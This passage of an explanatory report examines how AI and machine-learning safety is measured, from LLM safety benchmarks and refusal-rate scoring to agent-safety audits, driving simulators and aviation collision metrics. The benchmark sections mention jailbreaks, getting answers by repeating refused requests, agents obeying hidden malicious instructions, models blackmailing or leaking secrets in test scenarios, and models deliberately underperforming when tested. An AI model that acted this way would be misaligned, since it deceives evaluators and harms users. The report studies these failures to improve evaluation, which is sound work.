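Some training methods raise several scores at once, which would make the properties look related. Corso and colleagues therefore compared each model with the average of models trained by the same method. For most pairs of properties, one score explained less than a fifth of the variation in the other (R² below 0.2). The main exception was that models more robust to shift were also better calibrated on all three tasks. This seemed to come mostly from models first trained on a large general dataset. Original accuracy and adversarial robustness had a weak negative relation. A few other links appeared on only one task.

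This is consistent with accuracy on the line. Two of the three tasks are among those on which Miller and colleagues found a line, and Corso and colleagues saw the same lines there when they plotted raw accuracies. Their robustness score divides by original accuracy, which removes much of the relationship that the line describes, and what remains is nearly unrelated to the original score. Robustness to one shift also predicted robustness to another less well than original accuracy did. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports a similar problem for language models. It found that, once original accuracy was allowed for, results on two shifted test sets could be positively related for one model and negatively related for another.

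Several methods improved most scores at once. Combining the answers of several models raised the average of the five scores, which run from 0 to 1, by about 0.12, and starting from a model already trained on a large general dataset raised it by about 0.08. Other methods improved fewer scores. Training on deliberately altered images was the only method that gave large, consistent gains in adversarial robustness, but on the animal photographs it reduced both original accuracy and robustness to shift.

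Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) funded the work and published a summary of its implications for regulators. If improving one measured property usually leaves the others unchanged, it may also leave unmeasured properties unchanged, including performance in the real world. The summary therefore advises against a single technical test for reliability. The inference about real-world performance is an extrapolation, since all five scores come from test data and the study did not observe any system in use. It is still a sensible starting assumption, and it implies that developers should have to prove any claim that a better laboratory score will make a product more reliable.

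### Right once and right every time

All of these accuracies count one answer per question, but chatbots and other language models can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one correct answer in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%.

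The consistency score matters because repeated tries can show whether a model always fails on the same inputs or fails at random, which a single-try score cannot do. If a hospital uses a model to read 200 drug labels a day, and the model is right 97% of the time, it will make about six errors a day in either case. If it always misreads the same 3% of labels and always reads the others correctly, a thorough test will find the difficult labels, and staff can read those themselves. If it misreads any label 3% of the time at random, a label that it read correctly in the test is no safer than any other, and the chance of a day without errors is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. For a 99% chance of an error-free day, such a model could make no more than about one error in 20,000 readings.

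Close variants matter for a similar reason, because the hospital will test the model on some labels and then rely on it for others that look much the same.

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries. This makes it harder than a random selection of easy questions, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Questions about what is visible in a picture accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less on these than on questions about text and symbols.

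*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) uses a stricter standard, under which a model passes a benchmark of simple tasks only if it gets every one right. But a model that answers 1,000 independent questions without a mistake could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the hospital with 200 labels a day would have an error roughly every other day.

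### Errors with unknown consequences

These experiments end when the model gives its answer. In the chest X-ray study, missing a collapsed lung counted the same as missing a harmless abnormality. No doctor looked at the X-ray after the model gave its answer, and nobody followed the patients. The same is true when a hospital tests a finished model on its own past records.

This can make it unclear even which model is safer. In the example with 1,000 X-rays, R makes fewer errors than P overall but 30 more among the group of 750, so it could harm more patients if errors in that group are much more dangerous. Choosing between them requires the other factors in the risk sum, which have to come from observing patients.

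## Reviews of AI safety benchmarks

Companies that release language models often report scores on tests with "safety" in the name. In many of these tests, researchers send the model prompts that request something harmful and measure the refusal rate, which is the share of these prompts that the model declines.

Even an error-free count of refusals measures safety only if models that refuse more also lead to less harm. This is a question of construct validity, which means whether a test measures what its makers claim. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) contrasts construct validity with the consequences of using the test, which matter more for governing a product. Refusing more does not always reduce harm. A model that refuses everything scores 100%, but it also turns away a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach. *AIR-Bench 2024*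 (2024), a benchmark with prompts based on government regulations and company policies, notes that complete refusal may not be ideal.

Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers from leading conferences on computer vision and language, and found that most of the common metrics, such as accuracy, barely distinguish between types of error, a problem that predates safety benchmarks.

### What 210 benchmarks measure

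Yu and colleagues, in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks. They searched conference papers and preprints for words such as "safety", "bias" and "red teaming" together with "benchmark", then removed irrelevant papers by hand. Two of them classified ten benchmarks to settle the definitions. The whole team then divided up the work, and a second person checked each classification. After 160 benchmarks, further batches showed no new patterns, and the team stopped at 210. The percentages therefore describe this collection and may not hold for all benchmarks, and the team calls its counts indicative. Yu and colleagues define safety broadly, so the collection includes tests of privacy and social bias.

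Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed, 170 (81%) test only for known risks, using triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Another 33 search for new ways to trigger risks that researchers anticipate but don't fully understand. Five cover problems that other fields have documented but safety tests usually overlook, such as distribution shift, and two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. There will probably always be few benchmarks of this last kind, because it is hard to write a test for something nobody has thought of. Lists of known risks also go out of date. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), the successor to AIR-Bench 2024, adds 21 risks from regulations of 2024 to 2026, including theft of a model's weights and autonomous cyberattacks.

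Scoring is a more basic problem. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass/fail proportion, so a crude joke and instructions for making a poison each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as an industry standard.

Scoring refusals as pass/fail also misses answers that fall between refusing and helping. *RefusalBench* (Weidener et al., 2026) tested 18 leading models on prompts about biological research. When a request had both legitimate and dangerous uses, nine of the models hedged and then helped.

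AIR-BENCH Live gives half a point for a partial or evasive answer, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still got perfect scores for refusing to depict violence, produce adult content or assist child sexual abuse. The test sample has 2,680 prompts, or eight for each of 335 specific risks (an original and a variation, each in four languages). If the eight prompts were independent, a model that refused all of them could still comply up to 31% of the time on that risk (at 95% confidence). Translations of the same request are not independent, so the rate could be even higher.

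Someone who wants a harmful answer can also repeat the request. If a model refuses at random nine times out of ten, a person who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

### Weighting refusals by how common the requests are

A refusal rate also leaves out exposure. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

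The result estimates the fraction of all requests that the model answers but should have refused. The refusal rates come from AIR-Bench 2024, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The main example is Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. The table gives the paper's inputs, the results that follow from them and the results printed in the paper.

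| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Recomputed | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.000011 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0015 | 0.0115 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0090 | 0.0012 |

The last two rows of the short table swap the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content, and the latest version still has the error. The paper's appendix, which covers 20 models, gives refusal rates of 84.8% for violence and 80.6% for sexual content. The corrected results are 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content. Sexual output is therefore estimated to be about ten times as common as violent output, the reverse of what the short table shows.

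The corrected numbers support the paper's argument. Out of a million requests, the model would wrongly answer about 11 on self-harm and 11,500 on sexual content. This thousandfold difference is not apparent from the refusal rates of 97.8% and 80.6%.

The weighting doesn't change how models rank within a category, where every model gets the same weight, but it can change their ranking on the total, contrary to what Yu and colleagues say. In their data, Claude 3 Opus refused more often than the small Llama 3 model (8B) in every category except sexual content, where it refused 68.8% of requests against Llama's 80.2%. Opus also has the higher average refusal rate over the four categories, at 85.1% against 82.9%. But sexual content is so common that, in the weighted total, Opus wrongly answers 20.0 requests per 1,000 and Llama only 13.7.

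The total measures exposure to bad output, not harm, so it doesn't show that Llama is the safer model. An explicit story may hurt nobody, while one answer about self-harm may contribute to a death. Opus would score better again if each bad answer on self-harm counted for more than about 160 of any other kind, but the benchmark contains no information for determining the right weight.

The estimate of exposure is rough because it assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts in the same category. Real requests may be milder or more cleverly worded. Yu and colleagues also warn that WildChat's users may not be typical.

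To show what estimating harm from exposure would require, they calculate the yearly cost of copyright violations for a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten requests. They multiply 3.65 million requests a year by a 1% share of jailbreak attempts, a 1% chance that the model fails, a 0.1% chance of legal liability and a typical award of about $31,600, which gives about $10,000 a year after rounding. They present this as an illustration, and its inputs are weak. They had no figure for how many jailbreak attempts concern copyright, for instance. The $31,600 award is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of a range from $345 to $2.9 million that contains most awards. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, a few very large ones raise the average to more than ten times the midpoint, and the expected cost rises with it. Copyright costs are still easier to estimate than the harm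 from injuries that follow from a chatbot's advice, because courts record copyright awards and nobody keeps a comparable record of those injuries.

### General capability as a confounder

If a company releases a larger model with new safety training and its safety score rises, the larger size may account for the whole increase, because a model that understands questions better gives better answers on many tests, including those labeled as safety tests. People also give more capable models harder and riskier jobs, so capability can confound comparisons of harm as well as comparisons of safety scores.

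*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured the size of this effect in the models of the time. It combined each of 26 chat models' results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. In the table, 100% would mean the same order and −100% the reverse order. A higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

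| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks that people have written | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

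About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues reviewed largely tracked capability. A developer could raise a score on one of these by training a bigger model and advertise the increase as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They recommend that developers of every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Comparing the same model with and without the new safety training would control for capability more directly.

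If a benchmark's scores correlate highly with general capability, they can't show whether a company's safety work achieved anything. The property being measured can still be important. Fewer false answers about medicines, for example, would be good for patients whatever the cause. The negative correlations are a reason not to expect safety to improve automatically as models become more capable.

Very weak models pose a different problem because they can fail to do harm through incompetence. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five sets of tests on 26 small models of up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). On four of the five, a harmful response scored 0, a safe one 1 and an ambiguous one 0.5. Ambiguous verdicts dominated, and were more common for complex prompts and for replies that strayed from the prompt. A harmless model that answers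 every prompt with gibberish gets 0.5, the same as a dangerous model that refuses half of the prompts and fully complies with the other half. Shaik and colleagues found that changing only the treatment of ambiguous answers substantially changed the ranking.

Capability is harder to separate from safety in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. In July 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it works with. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Eighteen models had usable results on three of the benchmarks, but only five had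 results on AgentDojo. Here are four of the 18, with scores from 0 to 1, where higher is safer:

| Model | R-Judge (share of safe records recognised) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. It is also one of the least capable models, and AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safe if the agent attempts it and fails. How much this contributed to its score is unknown. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so they need not agree, but a developer who picked an agent by a single "safety score" would pick a different one depending on the benchmark.

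R-Judge's official score has a further defect. It is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labels every record "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results have a lower F1.

The audit also shows that a small sample of models can establish little. R-Judge and AgentHarm appeared to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation with an absolute value of at least 0.5.

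The correlations with capability were mixed. More capable models tended to complete more ordinary customer-service tasks (0.60, with 20 models). They tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets (−0.44, with 21 models), but this correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers added newer models, bringing the total to 40. Resistance to jailbreaks was almost unrelated to capability among 21 models (0.08) and somewhat related among 41 (0.34). Both changes could be due to chance. An analyst therefore can't assume that every safety score changes in the same direction as capability increases, or that a correction calculated for one set of models applies to another.

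One correlation remained after adjustment for capability. Models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks in a separate test (correlation 0.72, plausible range 0.17 to 0.97, 19 models). Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the result is evidence that AgentHarm measures compliance, but it is little evidence about other kinds of safety.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a larger study by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, also found that safety isn't a single quantity. The study applied statistical methods from exam design to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. The results fell into three groups, which a summary of the paper labels refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some benchmarks reward opposing behaviours, so averaging them can hide differences that a buyer needs to know about.

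### Testing the model that people actually use

Researchers usually test a language model through its API, a programming interface that lets their software send thousands of prompts directly to the model. Most people use an app or website, where the company adds instructions, filters and search tools. In this report's terms, the API gives access to the model, while the app or website gives access to something closer to the whole ML-enabled system.

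In August 2026, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared the two for ChatGPT. They took 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. They put each question to the same version of the model, GPT-5.3 Instant, through the API and through the public website, with and without web search. Three repetitions of each combination gave 4,812 responses, all within one week. These were the shares of correct answers:

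| | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, with search | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, no search | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, with search | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Without search, the website was 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the API. With search, accuracy fell in every case, and on SafetyBench the API's accuracy fell below the website's. An API test without search would always have overstated the accuracy users got.

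On SafetyBench without search, the API and the website chose different answers in about 10% of comparisons, but their accuracy differed by only 2.6 percentage points. The accuracy gap can be smaller because each system may be right on questions the other gets wrong. For example, if two systems disagree on ten questions out of 100, and one is right on six of them and the other on four, their accuracy differs by two points. Some of the disagreement was random, since repeated runs of the same system also disagreed with each other, in 8.2% of comparisons on the website and 4.3% through the API.

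Accuracy also depends only on the chosen option, not on the rest of the response. With search on, only about 4% of the web pages cited for a question were cited by both the API and the website. On SafetyBench without search, 39% of the API's responses gave only the chosen option, while nearly all of the website's included an explanation. These differences could leave a user who acts on the explanation or follows a link better or worse off without changing the score. Encarnación and colleagues did not assess the quality of the sources, so we can't tell which from their results.

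They also argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by sending the question again. The arithmetic of repeated attempts supports the concern, but their own evidence for it is thin: the model declined to answer only six times in the whole study, on four questions. The study covers one company's model, logged-out users and multiple-choice questions, which few people would type into a chatbot. (Randomised trials with real users are a better test of what people do with the answers.)

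The instructions that a company adds to a model can matter far more than the means of access. *MinorBench* (2025) tested whether six models refuse requests that are unsuitable for children under four system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of the requests under one system prompt and 97.0% under another. A school that buys a tutoring app built on this model learns almost nothing from a refusal rate measured without the app's instructions.

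Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that models may also deliberately underperform when they detect a test, which makes behaviour in tests a weaker guide to behaviour in use.

### The case for benchmarks as early warnings

Benchmarks can still reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, even if they do not predict how much harm a product will do. Simple Safety Tests, one of the sets that Shaik and colleagues used, is a quick check of minimum safety that consists of 100 short and obviously unsafe prompts. If a model gives instructions for suicide in response to one of them, the developer has found a defect that needs fixing, however rare such requests are. The developer learns much less if the model passes all 100.

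*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) argues that well-designed benchmarks can drive research and innovation, but acknowledges that they can also mislead, encourage narrow goals and differ from real-world data. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) claims that it can precisely track changes between versions of a model. On its fixed set of harmful requests, the largest Llama 2 model complied with 12% and the Llama 3 model of the same size complied with 35%. GPT-3.5 complied with 27% in June 2023, 11% in November 2023 and 16% in January 2024.

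Repeating the same prompts removes one confounder, the mix of requests. A jump from 12% to 35% is a good reason to investigate before release, but it is not yet evidence of more harm. GPT-3.5's compliance fell amid complaints that the model refused too much, and GPT-4o's compliance rate of 30%, higher than that of earlier GPT-4 models, fits OpenAI's decision to adopt a more tolerant policy. Distinguishing a defect from a change of policy requires reading the answers that changed. Detailed categories make this easier. On AIR-Bench 2024, for example, models generally refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders. A developer could examine and close that gap without knowing how many users it affects.

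## Simulation: testing a component inside the whole system

Engineers can use a simulator to see what a model's errors lead to without hurting anyone. They run the model in a virtual car or aircraft, let its output affect what happens next, and count the collisions. In driving, the component under test is often an object detector, which finds cars, cyclists and pedestrians in camera images or laser scans.

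### How benchmarks score an object detector

A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object closely enough. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all confidence levels. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this figure over classes such as cars and pedestrians.

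Suppose there are four cars around a vehicle, and its detector draws five boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Recall reaches 25%, 50% and 75% at precisions of 100%, 100% and 75%, so average precision is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.69. The detector misses the fourth car, and the score is the same whether that car is parked behind the vehicle or stopped in its path.

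Errors in different classes can also lower mAP by the same amount, because mAP gives each class equal weight. In a test with 100 cars and 100 pedestrians, missing a parked car behind the vehicle lowers recall for cars by one percentage point, and missing a pedestrian ahead lowers recall for pedestrians by the same amount.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard a car would have to brake because of each missed object and how much speed it would lose because of each phantom one. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. On one dataset, the detector CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but they would have reduced the car's speed by a third less in total because AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer. The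 method ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical on that dataset were outside the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend it for finding errors worth examining, not for certifying a system.

### Scoring a detector by its effect on the planner

The planner is the software that chooses the car's path. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed running it twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. The planner gives a probability for each place where the car might be over the next few seconds. The score measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

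difference = sum over places of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

where P is the probability with the true objects and Q the probability with the detected ones. The full score adds up these differences over several future moments.

In a simplified case, the planner can either brake or continue. When the detector reports a pedestrian ahead, the planner brakes with probability 0.9 and continues with probability 0.1. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the probabilities swap, and the difference is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.76. If the detector misses only a parked car behind the vehicle, the probabilities stay the same and the difference is zero.

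Philion and colleagues showed people scenes on which this score and the standard ones disagreed, and people agreed with this score 79% of the time. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, 2020) applied it to every entry in a public detection contest and found that it correlated only somewhat with mAP.

However, the size of a change in plan doesn't measure the harm it causes. A phantom object on an empty road may cause a harmless lane change, while braking half a second late for a real pedestrian is a small change that can kill. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) similarly argues that the score doesn't reflect the actual consequences of errors in many common traffic situations.

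In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested the different scores against simulated collisions. They installed 16 detectors in the same driving software, kept everything else constant, and drove each through 36 routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar comparison from their earlier work. Their safety score is based on whether a detector's box covers the whole object as seen from the car and doesn't place it too far away. The table shows the absolute value of each score's correlation with collisions.

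| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| nuScenes Detection Score, which adds errors in position, size, heading and speed | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Average precision with more weight on nearby objects | 0.955 | not tested |
| nuScenes score combined with the safety score | not tested | 0.925 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.77 | not tested |

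Ordinary accuracy predicted collisions well in these tests, and scores that account for an object's position relative to the car predicted them better. The planner-aware score did worse than average precision, although Schreier and colleagues used the same planner to compute the score and to drive. Their score was the average distance between the two planned paths, which is simpler than the measure Philion and colleagues proposed.

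The high correlations in the first column may not carry over to ordinary benchmarks. Schreier and colleagues scored the detectors on recordings of the same drives in which they counted the collisions, so the scores and the collision counts came from the same mix of scenes. They also included a half-trained version of each design, which widens the range of quality and tends to strengthen correlations. The advantage of such scores is speed. Computing them took about four minutes, while driving one detector through the routes took three days.

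A correlation alone can't show how many collisions a better score would prevent. Liao and colleagues used one to estimate that, for driverless cars that receive data from roadside sensors, a 7.5-point gain in detection score would cut collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They calculated the slope by multiplying the correlation (0.8) by the spread in collisions (2.34) and dividing by the spread in scores (5), which gives about 0.37 collisions per point. But 2.34 is the random variation expected from one year to the next, which doesn't depend on the detector. Counting collisions over four years instead of one would change the estimated reduction from 51% to 26%, even if the cars and the road were the same. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis rests on strong assumptions.

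### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test gives the planner a recorded drive and compares the path it proposes with the path the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, so its mistakes affect the rest of the drive, which they can't do in an open-loop test.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of test on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the closed-loop scores here come from simulations where other traffic reacts to the car.

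| Planner | Method | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Simple rules for following a lane and keeping a distance | 38 | 77 |
| Urban Driver | Imitates recorded drivers | 82 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | Imitates recorded drivers without any data on other vehicles | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 rule-based paths and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned long-range forecast | 84 | 92 |

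The planner with the best open-loop score had no information about other vehicles. It did well because a car's route and recent motion are usually enough to predict where a human driver will go. In closed-loop tests, its small errors accumulated until it left the road. IDM, by contrast, drove safely in one example but lost open-loop points because it chose a different lane from the human driver.

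PDM-Hybrid shows most clearly that the open-loop score can improve without any change in driving. It changes only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, and nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car made exactly the same manoeuvres while the open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84. An early version of this planner won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores.

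Newer open-loop tests such as NAVSIM check for more than imitation, including whether a planned four-second path would hit recorded traffic, leave the road or make too little progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published NAVSIM results with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short routes. The rank correlation between the two main scores was 0.90 across eight planners. Across seven planners, the rank correlation between distance from the human path and the main Bench2Drive score was only −0.36 (negative because a smaller distance is better), which could be due to chance.

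But the main closed-loop score, the Driving Score, multiplies the share of the route that the car completes by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, so it isn't a safety metric. A planner that completes the route and hits one pedestrian scores 50, while one that stops safely after 45% of the route scores 45. Across eight planners, NAVSIM's collision measure had a correlation of only 0.45 with the Driving Score, which is weak enough to be chance. SafeDrive had the best collision measure but came fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also state that the version of the test that produced these results records slow driving separately, so the cause is uncertain.

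Collision counts are closer to a safety metric if they are reported with the distance driven. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes an add-on that corrects the paths of an existing planner. On 220 simulated routes, the add-on reduced collisions by 17%, from 117 to 97. The car also got further along the routes, so collisions per kilometre fell by 31%, from 8.19 to 5.62.

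The same work shows that improving safety can reduce progress. When the researchers removed the part of the add-on that rewards progress, collisions on 36 of the routes fell from 10 to 2, but the car completed only 15 routes instead of 22. The shorter distance doesn't explain the improvement, because collisions per kilometre also fell by three quarters. *WorkIng* (2026), a study of driving through road works, notes that open-loop tests can't reveal this trade-off because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

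Open-loop tests can produce collision figures too. Liao and colleagues trained a complete driving model to give more weight to the near side of objects. The share of planned paths that hit something in recorded traffic fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, even though the model's standard detection score also fell slightly. This is encouraging evidence for safety-weighted training, but the recorded traffic couldn't react to the car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends treating open-loop scores as proxy evidence and supporting any strong claim with at least one test of each kind.

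### The risk ratio in aviation

Aviation has used a safety metric based on simulation for decades. Airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Real collisions are too rare to count, so engineers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, puts the chance that such an event is an actual collision at less than one in ten. The main metric is:

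risk ratio = chance of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ chance without it

According to the review, simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow its advice. These factors correspond to risk ratios of about 0.125 and 0.016.

Suppose engineers simulate a million encounters three times, first without a warning system and then with each of two systems:

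| | No system | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions that also happen without a system | 2,000 | 200 | 150 |
| New near-collisions | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Risk ratio | 1 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Encounters with an alert | 0 | 10,000 | 300,000 |

The second row counts encounters that would have ended safely if the system had not told a pilot to manoeuvre. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) reports these induced near-collisions separately, because a large number of them could mean that the system creates a hazard of its own. Engineers can identify them only by replaying the same encounter without the system.

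Y has the better risk ratio, but at least 298,000 of its 300,000 alerts are unnecessary. Pilots who receive so many unnecessary alerts may stop trusting the system. If they ignored one in five alerts at random, Y would leave 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 2,000 = 560 near-collisions, for a risk ratio of 0.28. X would then be safer, as long as pilots followed its advice. Engineers therefore report unnecessary alerts alongside the risk ratio. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), for instance, plots the two against each other for several systems, and cites a target risk ratio of 0.18 for small drones that meet aircraft broadcasting their position. The designers of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, optimised it with a large penalty for a collision and a smaller one for each alert.

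The risk ratio can also be used to evaluate a machine-learned component. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) compares detectors that look for other aircraft by counting near-collisions in a set of simulated encounters. Every encounter in the set would end in a near-collision if neither aircraft took avoiding action, so the risk ratio for that set is the share that still do when the detector is in use. The comparison can show whether detectors trained to avoid the riskiest errors prevent more near-collisions, regardless of their accuracy.

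A risk ratio is relative, so it doesn't give the expected number of collisions, which also depends on how often aircraft meet and how dangerous those meetings are. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of air taxis, assumes a ratio of 0.005 for ACAS X instead of simulating the system. This is reasonable only if air taxis meet each other in much the same ways as the aircraft in the simulations that produced the ratio.

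### Measuring a run-time monitor

Run-time monitors raise the same trade-off between safety and usefulness. In simulation, engineers can calculate the three measures proposed in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* directly:

safety gain = harm without the monitor − harm with it

residual hazard = harm with the monitor − harm with a perfect model

availability cost = useful operation without the monitor − useful operation with it

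Suppose a simulated taxi collides in 8 of 100 runs without a monitor, in 3 with one, and in none with a perfect detector. The safety gain is 5 collisions per 100 runs and the residual hazard is 3. If the taxi covers 900 kilometres with the monitor instead of 1,000, the availability cost is 10%. A monitor that kept the taxi stationary would have the maximum safety gain and an availability cost of 100%.

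The paper tests a real monitor in CARLA. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the monitor stops the car if the camera image has too little contrast or if the detector's boxes appear implausibly. The researchers ran this scene 53 times with different image faults and calculated the three measures in two ways:

| | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
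| Counting detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Counting accidents and stopped time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first count, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors and raised few false alarms. By the second, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's driving time by 80%, because one false alarm stops the car for the rest of the run. If a monitor gave a false alarm on 1% of images at random, only about 11% of 220-image runs would have none. The researchers assumed that the car never starts again after stopping, which overstates how much driving time a real taxi would lose.

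In another of the paper's examples, a false alarm can itself be dangerous. A drone that has to make an emergency landing uses a monitor to reject unsafe landing sites. If the monitor rejects the only safe site, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is.

### What simulation controls and what it assumes

In simulation, engineers can run the same scenario with and without a system, so differences in weather, road type and traffic can't confound the comparison. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* to isolate the effect of perception errors. They simulated cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights 8,695 times normally and 9,661 times with a deliberate error in the information that reached the planner. Missed vehicles, phantom vehicles and delays significantly increased the odds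 of a collision. Gradual linear drift in the information brought vehicles closer together but didn't significantly increase collisions, so the distance between vehicles was an imperfect proxy for collisions.

Simulation results can vary even when the starting conditions are identical. According to Wang and colleagues, the same planner's Driving Score in CARLA can vary by about 5 points from run to run, yet most published scores come from a single run. Engineers need repeated runs before they can attribute a small difference in score to the system.

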